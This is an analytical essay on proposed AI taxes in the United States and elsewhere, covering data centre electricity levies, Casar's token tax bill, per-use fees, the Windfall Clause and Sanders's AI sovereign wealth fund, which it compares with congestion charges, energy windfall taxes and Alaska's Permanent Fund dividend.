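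Legislators would also have to define what they were taxing. Albrecht asks whether the tax would cover a chip that renders a video game, or a laptop that runs code. Companies could relabel their computing to escape a narrow definition, while a broad one would tax everything with a processor. Road charges raise this problem only in marginal cases, such as disputes about taxis or electric cars, because people generally agree on what a car is and when it has crossed a boundary.

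### A cost too small to see

Several federal proposals from the summer of 2026 target data centres. The Data Center Community Reinvestment Act, by Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon, would charge data centres over one megawatt a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity they use. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies taxed electricity use of 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

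That is a lot of money for the government but very little for any one person. If data centres passed on the whole tax and every American bore an equal share, each would pay about $5 a year, a little over half of a single $9 toll in Manhattan. If a chatbot uses one watt-hour to answer a question, about as much as an LED bulb uses in six minutes, a thousand questions would cost one cent in tax. Users could not notice this, let alone learn from experience that it was bearable.

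The benefits would be hard to see as well. Salinas would let the government spend the money on public lands, affordable housing, hazardous waste sites and infrastructure, so few people would connect a repaired trail in Oregon with a server in Virginia. Senator Ron Wyden, also of Oregon, has proposed a tax on the gross receipts of data centre operators and wants to give people harmed by AI priority for the revenue. He published a draft in August and invited suggestions on how to spend the money.

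Virginia's electricity tax has the same weakness. Governments can keep taxes like these for decades with little public complaint, but that is closer to indifference than to the acceptance pollsters found in Stockholm.

### A levy that pays the neighbours

A data centre levy is more like a road charge if the money goes to the people who live nearby. They put up with noise, strained water supplies and higher bills that they didn't choose, much as people in a city centre put up with traffic. Faivre and Cen report that in Ohio's data centre corridor, the utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect their electricity bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres.

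A data centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise $8.76 million. If the surrounding county had 20,000 households and returned all the money as a credit on their electricity bills, each would get $438 a year, or $36.50 a month. If AEP Ohio's $27 was also a monthly figure, the credit would more than cover it. The tax rate is the same as that of the levy that costs Americans $5 a year, but the households receiving the credit would easily notice it.

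Such a credit has most of the features an earmark needs to win support. It arrives soon, it relates to the harm, and households can check it without relying on anyone's statistics. If the bill names the source, the credit also avoids the problem with the Swiss carbon rebate, which most people didn't know they were getting. Ohio's regulator instead tries to prevent higher bills by requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, so that other customers don't end up paying for power lines that a data centre requested but didn't use. That may protect households better than a tax, but their bills won't show the increase they avoided.

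Unlike drivers under a congestion charge, a data centre's neighbours would receive the levy's revenue and pay almost none of it. They would need little persuading to support the levy, but it might change their opinion of the data centre. Many towns have just voted to restrict data centres, so operators may come to want such a levy more than the neighbours do.

Operators could also build elsewhere. A driver who needs to reach central Stockholm can't choose another destination, but a company planning a data centre can choose the next county or another country. Leddy quotes the Tax Foundation's argument that federal plans to remove tax breaks from American data centres could drive investment overseas. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects companies to build in America even without subsidies because demand is so strong. If he is right, a modest local levy wouldn't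 deter many of them either, and existing data centres can't easily move. A town that doesn't want more data centres may not mind if operators build elsewhere.

### Casar's bill

Casar introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044, on 6 August 2026. The summary in PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, from a service that tracks legislation, sets out how the tax would work. A company that develops or sells access to large AI models would make two calculations each year and pay whichever gave the higher amount:

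- 2% of the market value of the tokens it processed
- 3% of what it earned from AI services, including certain dealings with related companies

Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, that the double calculation would stop companies from gaming the tax by changing the definition of a token. A company that sells all its tokens at the market price would always owe more under the 3% rule. The token rule would apply only when a company earns less than two thirds of what its tokens are worth, as it might if it gave many of them away.

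Suppose a company processes tokens with a market value of $1 billion but earns only $600 million, because millions of people use its free chatbot. The earnings rule gives $18 million and the token rule $20 million, so it pays the larger amount, $20 million, and would owe more if it gave away more. The bill's token tax would therefore work mainly as a tax on free use, and the company could reduce it by letting free users ask fewer questions. The effect on subscribers would be small, since 3% of a $20 monthly subscription is 60 cents.

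Both rates would rise with unemployment. The starting rates would apply while U-4, which counts the unemployed plus people who have given up looking for work, is at 5% or lower. Casar wants the tax to stay low unless AI causes large job losses. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) quotes a supporter, Brown University computer scientist Serena Booth, who argues that the tax will raise little if the industry's predictions about lost jobs are wrong. But U-4 counts people regardless of why they are out of work, so the rates would also rise in an ordinary recession that had nothing to do with AI. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

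Casar cites the Universal Service Fund as a model for an adjustable rate. American telephone companies pay into the fund, and regulators adjust the rate every quarter. The example is awkward for someone who wants companies to bear the tax, because telephone companies commonly add the fee to their customers' bills as a separate line.

The House referred the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) to the Committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means, according to the U.S. Congress' record of the bill. Three other Democrats had signed on by 20 August, and the House has not voted on it. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

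### Other proposals for per-use fees

| Who proposed it | Charge | Use of the money | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Casar, member of Congress | The higher of 2% of token value or 3% of earnings, rising with unemployment | Public jobs | Bill in committee |
| Mark Cuban, investor | Less than 50 cents per million tokens | Federal revenue | Suggestion |
| Tom Steyer, candidate for governor of California | "A fraction of a cent" per unit of data, on corporate use | State investment fund, jobs and training | Lapsed with his candidacy |
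| Mallory McMorrow, state senator in Michigan | Token tax on commercial use | Apprenticeships | Campaign proposal |
| Gabriel Weinberg, founder of DuckDuckGo | 10% on top of token charges | Displaced workers | Suggestion |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 3% of earnings from model use | Redistribution | Suggestion |

Cuban's May 2026 proposal would tax commercial providers and exempt open-source models and AI that runs on people's own devices, according to Digital Today. He expected the tax to raise about $10 billion a year, according to Stocktwits' *Billionaire Mark Cuban Says Crypto's Biggest Players Now Want More Regulation* (2026). At 50 cents per million tokens, raising that much would require taxing at least 20 quadrillion tokens a year.

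Steyer's phrase shows how little a price per token means to most people. A tenth of a cent is a fraction of a cent, but charged on every token it would come to $1,000 per million tokens, 2,000 times Cuban's maximum. Steyer surely had something far smaller in mind. In *A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era*, Steyer (2026) promised to ask Californians to vote on the tax. That vote would have been the closest thing yet to a congestion charge referendum on AI, and like those in Edinburgh and Manchester, it would have been held before anyone had paid the charge. By August the Democrat hoping to succeed the governor was Xavier Becerra, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Billionaire Mark Cuban Blasts ‘Insane’ Ro Khanna Wealth Tax Proposal*. The Tom Steyer campaign's *Tom Steyer Unveils “A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era” Plan* had complained that Becerra had no plan to tax AI companies.

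Bill Gates has also called for taxes on tokens and robots, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. McElroy (2026) reports in *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* that a British think tank raised the idea of a token tax in August.

### The research case for token taxes

Irwin and colleagues at Oxford make the fullest argument for a token tax, which they would add as a percentage of the price at the point of sale. If the tax is 10% and a customer's tokens cost $1, the AI company pays the government 10 cents. They would tax only final consumption, so AI sales between businesses would be exempt, and they would also exempt companies below some level of revenue. They want the tax to apply where the customer is, so that a country without its own AI companies could still collect it.

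The government would have to check what companies reported. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers, which rent out the servers, do this in three stages. The provider would first try to verify the number of tokens without seeing how the model works. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use for that kind of model, a method borrowed from Norway's oil taxes. As a last resort, the AI company would have to open its model to auditors. Researchers haven't yet solved the problems at the first two stages, so for now only the last and most intrusive would work.

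Much of this machinery seems unnecessary for the tax they describe. A government that takes 10% of a customer's bill needs to know the bill, and tax inspectors have long experience of checking sales records. The number of tokens matters only if the company hides some sales or gives tokens away. Irwin and colleagues do need the count to compare their tax with a tax on calculations. They argue that a token tax would stay the same when engineers make a model twice as efficient, because the number of tokens stays the same. That is true of a fixed fee per token, but under their own percentage tax the payment would fall if the company passed on the saving as a lower price.

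They answer several other objections. Gradual introduction and high thresholds could limit the damage to innovation. The United States, which threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed digital services, would find it harder to bully a group of countries on the scale of the EU than a single one. They concede that the system would be expensive to run but expect the revenue to outweigh the cost, though they estimate neither. They also list how much of the tax customers would end up paying as a question for economists to research. Irwin was presenting the idea at a seminar in October 2026, according to INET Oxford's *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*, and no government has adopted it.

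### What 50 cents per million tokens would cost

At Cuban's maximum rate, the fee for a short question and answer, which might come to 1,000 tokens, would be a twentieth of a cent. An agent that reads long documents and checks its own work can use millions of tokens in a day, and the fee would be 50 cents per million.

| Use | Tokens | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| One short exchange | 1,000 | 0.05 cents |
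| Twenty exchanges a day for a year | 7.3 million | $3.65 |
| An agent for one day | 5 million | $2.50 |
| The agent for 250 working days | 1.25 billion | $625 |
| New York's toll for one day | | $9 |
| New York's toll for 250 working days | | $2,250 |

A chatbot user would need 18,000 short exchanges in a day to owe as much as a driver entering Manhattan, so for most people a fee at this rate would be much smaller than a congestion charge. The owner of the agent would come closer, paying just over a quarter of the toll each day, and someone who ran four such agents would pay slightly more than the toll.

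Users also can't easily predict the fee. Some models work through a problem in hidden tokens before they answer, and if those counted, an exchange with 1,000 visible tokens could involve 20,000 in total and incur a one-cent fee. David Friedman, a critic of Cuban's plan, notes that Mandarin takes two to three times as many tokens as English, and some less common languages 10 to 15 times as many, according to the AI Daily Brief newsletter. Cuban's fee would therefore charge speakers of those languages more for the same conversation. In Geneva people preferred a toll they could remember, and in Edinburgh fewer than half knew what they would pay. Even fewer would know what they would pay under a fee that depends on hidden tokens.

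### Falling prices

Friedman also objects that token prices are falling so fast that a fixed fee will soon be either crushing or, if the government keeps cutting it, worthless. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) reports Friedman's figure for the fall as roughly two-hundredfold a year. A much slower decline would cause the same problem. Suppose a million tokens cost $5 today and the price falls to a tenth each year. The table compares Cuban's 50-cent fee with a 10% tax, which starts at the same amount.

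| Per million tokens | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price before tax | $5.00 | 50 cents | 5 cents |
| Fixed fee | 50 cents | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| Fixed fee as a share of the price | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |
| 10% tax | 50 cents | 5 cents | half a cent |

If the price only halved each year, the fixed fee would reach 40% of the price after two years. At Friedman's rate of decline, the fee would be 20 times the price after one year.

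A customer might not notice the fixed fee at first, because the price including the fee would still fall, from $5.50 per million tokens to $1 and then to 55 cents. But the total fee grows when people respond to cheaper tokens by using more of them. Suppose a small firm uses one million tokens today, ten million next year and a hundred million the year after. It spends $5 before tax each year, so the 10% tax stays at 50 cents. The fixed fee rises from 50 cents to $5 and then to $50, ten times what the firm pays for the AI itself.

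A fixed fee makes sense when it matches a fixed harm. New York's $9 toll does, because the delay that one car causes doesn't shrink when cars get cheaper. An electricity tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour also fits quite well, since a kilowatt-hour strains the local grid about as much next year as this year, however many tokens it produces. It is much harder to name a harm that each token does. As Friedman says, a million tokens might replace a lawyer's afternoon of work or generate a lot of spam. His example is a good argument for a percentage tax if the aim is to share the gains.

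The percentage tax in the example collects 50 cents from the firm every year, although the firm is doing a hundred times as much with AI. If AI replaced workers because it was cheap, the revenue might not keep up with the jobs lost. Casar's bill, which also uses percentages, relies on its link to unemployment to make up the difference.

### Foreign models and models that companies run themselves

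Cities want drivers to avoid a congestion charge by taking the train, but a company that avoids a token fee by using a foreign model still has the same effect on jobs, and the government loses the revenue. Friedman argues that a fee on American providers would in effect subsidise foreign ones, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, agrees.

Their argument is strongest when the government taxes providers based on their own location. A tax based on the customer's location would cover foreign providers too. Faivre and Cen note that governments outside the United States already tax digital services this way and collect the money from the seller at checkout. A government can enforce such a tax on a large company that wants to keep selling in the country. It has less power over a small foreign provider, or over a multinational that buys its AI through an office abroad.

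Wossnig simulated the economy of a country that imports its AI. The largest lasting gain in the simulation is the licence fee that local firms pay to the AI model's foreign owner, and compute and token taxes largely miss it. A tax on the foreign company's local sales, or on the fee as it leaves the country, does better. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax at the customer's end, which is quite close to such a sales tax, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Wossnig stresses that his results depend on the simulation's assumptions.

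Companies can also download a model and run it on their own machines. Suppose this costs a firm $100,000 a year more than buying tokens from a provider. At a fee of 50 cents per million tokens, a firm that uses 100 million tokens a day owes $18,250 a year and stays with the provider. A firm that uses a billion a day owes $182,500 and leaves. The heaviest users would leave first, and those are the companies Steyer and Casar most wanted to reach. Fewer firms would leave at a lower rate, which is also why Faivre and Cen doubt that a modest tax would push ordinary companies to build their own AI.

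Each proposal handles these firms differently. Cuban would exempt them. Under Casar's bill, a company that runs a freely available model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, but an inspector would probably struggle to establish that. A firm that dismissed ten people might run the same model for the same work as a firm that never hired them. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, and hardware that reports how its owner uses it. Luckey objects that a token tax means building an apparatus to monitor AI use, and he would be at least partly right if such a register were created.

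An electricity tax needs none of this, because it applies no matter whose model the servers are running. It would cover a firm that rented space in a large data centre to run its own model. If the law had a threshold like the one megawatt in Salinas's bill, though, a firm with a few machines in the basement would be exempt. Irwin and colleagues would welcome a combination of taxes for this reason.

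### What a trial would measure

Stockholm's trial showed the charge's effect clearly because traffic had been fairly steady before it, but AI use isn't steady. If use grew by 10% a month and a fee cut it by 10%, it would rise by 75% over seven months, the length of Stockholm's trial, instead of 95%. People would still see rapid growth, and supporters and opponents could argue over whether the fee had prevented another 20 points of it. Token prices would also be changing, so customers couldn't tell the fee from the seller's own price changes.

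Ending a trial fee on AI use would also have little noticeable effect. Stockholm's queues came back within weeks, but ending an AI fee would only make a falling price fall a little further. A government could learn more by charging the fee in some places and comparing them with others, as Yang did with driving times in New York. This would show how much the fee reduced use and how much sellers added to their prices. The results would be useful to officials, but unlikely to change voters' minds the way a quicker drive to work can.

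Status quo bias could still make a fee seem normal. A 60-cent charge on a monthly subscription bill might become as familiar as the fees on a telephone bill. But only the small minority of users who subscribe would see that charge, and free users who were allowed fewer questions might well blame the company.

### What people would get for the fee

People who kept using AI under a levy would get no benefit comparable to the faster trip that drivers get from a congestion charge. A chatbot can be slow at busy times, but the company that owns the servers can charge more at those times or add capacity without the government's help.

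The main benefit Casar promises is employment. If the tax delayed some layoffs, the affected workers would never know they had been at risk, but the jobs it paid for would be easier to see. His bill would put all the revenue into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department, which would give grants to states, cities, schools and charities to hire people. The jobs would have to be full-time, with health insurance and paid leave, and the agency would have to report on them within a year of the first grant.

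Whether people noticed would depend on the number of jobs. Cuban's $10 billion a year would pay for about 167,000 jobs if each cost $60,000 with insurance. A rise of one percentage point in American unemployment puts around 1.7 million people out of work, so the money would employ about one in ten of them. Casar's rates would rise at that point, but the fund would still have to start hiring in the middle of the slump it was meant to soften.

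The earmark is also very broad. The bill lists 17 areas for the grants, from child care and housing to conservation and local news, and up to a fifth of the fund could go to training. Steyer's list included the electricity grid, wildfire prevention and new parks. Such a list gives many organisations a reason to support the tax, as the transit projects did in New York, and unions of teachers and public employees have already endorsed Casar's bill. It gives ordinary voters less reason, because they can't check the results as easily as Londoners could check for new buses. A narrower promise, such as a child care place for every parent on a county's waiting list, would be easier to check but also easier to break if revenue fell short.

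### A tax on companies or a tax on questions

The bill can sound like a tax on companies or a tax on users. In his announcement, Casar described it as making big AI companies pay their fair share, but its official title describes a tax "on artificial intelligence token usage". An opponent could call that a tax on every question people ask a chatbot. That would be an exaggeration, since each question costs so little, but it would be easy to remember.

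Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, who supports an AI levy, has distanced his proposal from a tax on usage. The stated purpose of his bill to help workers displaced by AI, the U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), includes raising money from AI infrastructure "rather than taxing artificial intelligence usage or innovation directly".

Sellers could also influence the framing. If a provider listed a "federal AI tax" on each receipt, customers would see a cost they might otherwise have missed, and who had imposed it. Employers in the government's jobs programme could put up signs crediting the tax, but few of the customers reading the receipts would see them.

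Party politics could decide the outcome before any of these details do. All four sponsors of the House bill are Democrats. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) found Republicans divided in June. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota warned that taxing AI would slow it down and send it to other countries, such as China, while Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called the push to tax the companies "not bad". Hawley mainly wanted working people to have a say over data centres and not face higher electricity rates, so a levy that pays people living near data centres seems more likely to win votes from both parties than a tax on tokens.

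## Windfall levies and public shares in AI companies

A windfall levy targets the gains of AI companies' owners, unlike compute taxes and per-use fees, which charge companies for their activity. It can be a tax on exceptional profits, a percentage of revenue, a promise to give away future profits, or a transfer of shares. The choice matters because the best-known AI companies lose money, and Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI therefore pay no federal corporate income tax.

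Suppose an AI company has revenue of $20 billion, loses $5 billion a year and is worth $800 billion. Some years later it has revenue of $400 billion, makes a profit of $200 billion and is worth $4 trillion. The table assumes that an ordinary profit for such a company would be $50 billion and that the world economy produces $120 trillion a year.

| Levy | While it loses money | Once it is very profitable |
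|---|---|---|
| 33% tax on profit above the ordinary level | Nothing | $49.5 billion a year |
| 3% of revenue | $600 million a year | $12 billion a year |
| Pledge under the windfall clause | Nothing | $800 million a year |
| Transfer of half the shares | Shares worth $400 billion | Shares worth $2 trillion |

The share transfer looks far larger than the rest, but it brings in shares, not cash. To pay out 5% of their value each year, the fund holding them would need $20 billion a year from the loss-making company, equal to the company's entire revenue.

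### A percentage of revenue

Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a 3% levy on revenue from model use in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He called it a "token tax", though it would not depend on the number of tokens. Axios added that it could raise trillions of dollars. Raising $1 trillion in a single year at 3% would require AI companies to have revenue of about $33 trillion, roughly the size of the whole American economy, so the estimate depends mainly on how much AI revenue grows. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei no longer gave a rate. He wrote that taxes on "relevant companies", or a higher capital gains tax, could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour.

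A revenue levy is simple to calculate and reaches companies that make no profit, but it isn't really a tax on windfalls. A 3% levy on $10 billion of revenue is $300 million, which is 6% of the profit of a company that earns $5 billion and 60% of the profit of one that earns $500 million. The levy also grows with every sale, which gives companies a reason to pass it on to customers that they wouldn't have under a tax on pure profit.

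### A promise made in advance

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise, before any of them had a serious prospect of earning enormous profits, to donate part of those profits. The share would rise in brackets, like an income tax, with profits measured against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

| Part of a company's profit, as a share of gross world product | Share it would donate |
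|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, for a total of $488 billion for the year.

The pledge was meant to be cheap to make. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of ever earning this much. Discounting future payments by roughly 10% a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. This low cost also supports their legal argument. American directors have to act in the company's interest, but courts let companies give to charity and judge a decision by what the directors knew at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the pledge to the stock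 options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay for a small company and ended up worth more than $5 billion.

Both arguments weaken as the windfall becomes more likely. If the chance is 20% instead of 1%, the expected cost rises to about $13 billion, which directors would find much harder to explain to shareholders.

O'Keefe and colleagues agree that a government tax on the windfall might be better overall than a pledge by companies to donate it. But they argue that a pledge needs only the consent of a few companies, while a tax needs a political majority, and that a pledge can send money abroad. A pledge therefore avoids the need to win votes, but it also gives the public no say in how much companies donate or how the money is used. Sending money abroad might also be unpopular, if Oregon voters' preference for local road taxes is any guide.

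### Half the shares

Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) is the best-known proposal for a transfer of shares, an idea that comes from *Sharing the Algorithm*, by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz. The bill's tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centres, the computing equipment behind them, or advanced robotics. "AI services" covers only models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust every year.

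A company with 100 shares would pay by issuing another 100 to a public fund, which would then own half the company. This would apply to every class of share, so founders who control a company through shares with extra votes would also lose half their voting power. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies would have 90 days to issue the shares. In the same period, a company with both AI and other businesses would have to split them, and the fund would get half of the AI part.

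The president would nominate seven commissioners from lists that congressional leaders supply. The commissioners would manage the fund, vote its shares and place representatives on company boards. These representatives could put workers' welfare or public safety ahead of profit, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% annual payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion and there are about 340 million Americans. But the bill only authorises Congress to spend the 5%, and it lists health care, education and housing as possible uses alongside direct payments, so Congress would decide each year whether to pay people directly.

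Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill also has the same early January 2027 deadline as Casar's.

President Trump has discussed a much smaller, voluntary version. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported very preliminary talks about OpenAI giving the government a 5% stake, in the hope that other AI companies would do the same. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $50 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $7.

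### The objections

Many people's first objection is that the government would be taking private property. In *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders may challenge the law as unconstitutional. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that taxes don't have to be in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore the oyster beds. The case supports payment in kind, but taking half of a company and seats on its board is very different from taking a share of a season's shells, so it's hard to say how much weight a court would give it.

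The moral argument depends on who owned the resource to begin with. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute wrote, in a post cited by Thomson Reuters, that the funds in Norway and Alaska hold money from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders's bill declares AI a public resource because companies trained their models on books, conversations and computer code that millions of people wrote. This is a decent argument for some public claim on the companies that train models, but it doesn't explain why the claim should be half. It also applies poorly to makers of warehouse robots or computer chips, which the bill would tax too.

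The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* argues that the tax would slow innovation. Supporters can answer that a one-time tax on existing shares leaves companies with the same reasons to invest afterwards, because the owners keep half of later earnings and the fund bears half of later spending. That holds when a company pays for projects with profits or loans, but not when it sells shares, because the tax would then apply again. The company would have to issue a share to the fund for every new share it issued to investors or staff.

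Suppose a company is worth $200 million, split equally between the fund and private owners. It sells $10 million of new shares to pay for a project that turns out to be worth exactly $10 million, so the company is now worth $210 million. The fund still owns half, or $105 million, and the new investor's shares must be worth the $10 million she paid. That leaves the original private owners with $95 million, a loss of $5 million, even though the project was worth what it cost. They break even only if the project is worth $20 million. Companies that lose money depend heavily on selling shares, so this part of the bill would hurt young companies most.

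The $200 million threshold would also give some owners a reason to keep their companies from growing, because a company just below it keeps all its shares and a company just above it gives up half. O'Keefe and colleagues avoided this problem in their own plan by choosing brackets that always leave a company better off for earning more. Sanders could do the same by letting the public's share rise gradually with a company's size. The bill would still tax companies that left the country if they kept their American managers or most of their shareholders, but it can't do much about a founder who starts a company abroad.

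Officials could collect half of a company's shares without deciding what the company is worth, which they would have to do to tax its value in cash. But the payout would depend on the share price. The Congressional Research Service warned in August that American share prices were historically high and that a bubble might burst. Sanders's office says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses and the government would not. The Treasury would indeed owe nothing, but a fund that owned half of a company would bear half of any fall in its value. If prices fell by a third, the payment would fall from about $1,030 a person to less than $700.

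Some critics worry more about how ownership would affect the government. DeHaven doubts that it can investigate companies it partly owns or regulate them neutrally. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) makes a similar point about voluntary stakes, which would give the government a financial reason to help the companies grow. The American Action Forum fears that representatives with the same goals on every board would lead competitors to coordinate. The bill forbids this, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban.

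Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that the commissioners would be protected from political pressure, as the Federal Reserve is, and that the realistic alternative, voluntary deals, is worse. They expect such deals to give the public shares without votes, in private bargains that a later administration could undo. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, adds that an act of Congress would be more transparent and accountable, and that the government would get the shares for free. I find this a convincing case against private deals but a weaker defence of the commission, because one party can hold the presidency, the Senate and the House, and so control both the lists of candidates and the choice of commissioners from them.

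### Why Stockholm's experience mostly doesn't apply

A good windfall levy would not change what chatbots cost or how they work, so the public could see its effect only in the government's accounts.

People who pay nothing from day to day would worry instead about investment, jobs or government control. Finding out whether those worries are justified takes years, so someone who thinks public ownership will ruin the AI industry won't learn much from seven months without problems.

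A share transfer would also be hard to run as a trial. The fund could return the shares after a year, but the 90-day split between AI and other businesses would be difficult to undo, and investors who had sold wouldn't get their old holdings back. Share prices would move as soon as investors thought the bill might pass, so a before-and-after comparison wouldn't be clean. A 3% revenue levy could run for two years and stop, though companies would probably try to delay billing customers until after it ended.

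Three findings from the road charges could still matter, because they don't depend on traffic or daily payments. People respond when they believe in how the money is used, they notice benefits that reach them directly, and they tend to defend what already exists. Energy companies and Alaska's oil provide some evidence on each.

### The energy windfall taxes after 2022

Oil and gas prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and energy companies made large profits while households struggled with their bills. In October the European Union agreed on a temporary levy of at least 33% on fossil fuel companies' profits more than 20% above their annual average for 2018 to 2021. A company that had averaged €1 billion a year and made €3 billion in 2022 would owe at least 33% of €1.8 billion, or €594 million.

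Britain had started its own levy in May 2022, on profits from North Sea oil and gas. It announced the tax together with support for households, including £400 off each one's energy bill. The discount was easy to notice, but it cost more than £11 billion. The government expected the levy to raise about half that in its first year, so it borrowed much of the money.

Polls in Britain found large majorities for a windfall tax on oil companies before it existed, as American polls now do for taxes on AI companies. There is less evidence of public opinion after the tax began than there is for road charges, so the best evidence of lasting support is indirect. The British levy began at 25% and was due to end by December 2025. Conservative governments raised it to 35% and moved the end date to 2028 and then 2029. Labour raised it to 38% and moved the date to 2030. Politicians of both parties evidently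 saw little risk in keeping it, though they also needed the money. Oil companies complained that the tax had continued after the high prices that justified it had ended, and that it was driving investment out of the North Sea.

This is encouraging for supporters of an AI levy, but in 2022 people could see the windfall on their own bills, and the levy gave part of it back. AI companies' gains are mostly in their share prices, and few customers feel that they paid for them. The European formula also required a normal level of profit for comparison, and it counted an average loss as zero. Under that formula, an AI company that made its first €1 billion after ten years of losses would owe tax on the whole amount.

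### Alaska's dividend

In November 1976 Alaskans voted to put a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income into a permanent fund, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska Ballot Proposition 2, Permanent Fund Amendment (1976)*. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident, including children, an equal yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. Jay Hammond, the governor behind the fund, hoped that people who got a cheque would protect it from politicians.

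In 1999, Alaska faced large deficits and asked voters whether it could use some of the Permanent Fund's earnings to help balance the budget. Under the wording in Ballotpedia's *Alaska Permanent Fund to Balance State Budget Advisory Question (1999)*, the state would do so only after it had paid the dividends and protected the fund against inflation. About 83% voted no.

Ordinary self-interest explains much of the vote, although the result is also a striking example of people defending what they have. Even the official case for a yes vote, the Alaska Division of Elections' *Alaska Special Election Statement in Support* (1999), projected that dividends would fall from more than $1,700 to $1,300 in 2002 before growing again. A family of four stood to lose about $1,600 that year. Voters may also have doubted that the legislature would stop at that cut.

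Attachment to the dividend seems to have grown with time. *Executive Summary of Findings from a Survey of Alaska Voters* (Harstad, 2017) reports, from interviews with 1,004 voters, that the dividend mattered far more to their finances than it had in 1984, two years after the payments began. BIEN, a network that promotes basic income, reports that most respondents preferred a new state income tax to losing the dividend, a marked change from 1984. It also reports that 84% agreed that residents, as the fund's owners, were entitled to an equal share of its earnings. Support dropped to 50% when the question mentioned dividends for millionaires. An organisation that campaigns for cash payments commissioned the survey, so the wording may have raised support, but the change since 1984 is consistent with the 1999 vote.

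The dividend's popularity has kept it in place but has done less to protect its size. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut it by about half to save money, and a year later the state's Supreme Court ruled that legislators could decide the amount each year, regardless of the old formula. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in Sanders's bill. Some Alaskans accept smaller dividends to protect public services. In *Alaska Public Policy Issues* (2019), a poll taken during a fight over budget cuts, 54% were convinced by the argument that paying dividends while cutting services such as education was short-sighted, and 44% were not.

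### What an AI dividend would need

Sanders's proposed payment of about $1,000 would match Alaska's 2025 dividend, so people would notice it. A separate cheque once a year is also much harder to miss than the Swiss carbon rebate. People could easily miss the $7 from a voluntary stake in one company.

Finding the cash would be harder than in Alaska, where the fund started with cash royalties and spread them over many investments. An AI fund would start with shares in companies that mostly pay small dividends or none. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that it could sell some shares each year without losing its influence. If it sold 5% of its holding every year and received no new shares, a 50% stake in a company would shrink to about 30% after ten years. That may still be enough to influence the company, but not to block a decision alone. The fund could also borrow against its shares, but it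 might have to sell them if prices fell.

The bill would give Congress the same power over the payment that Alaska's legislators have. A fixed formula would make the promise more credible and take some of the decision away from politicians when the budget is tight. The amount would still vary from year to year, because it would be 5% of a volatile fund.

If Alaska is a guide, Americans would come to defend their cheques, and perhaps care much less about the public's board seats. That could work against Sanders's aim of letting the public slow AI down, because slowing it down would probably lower share prices and everyone's next payment.
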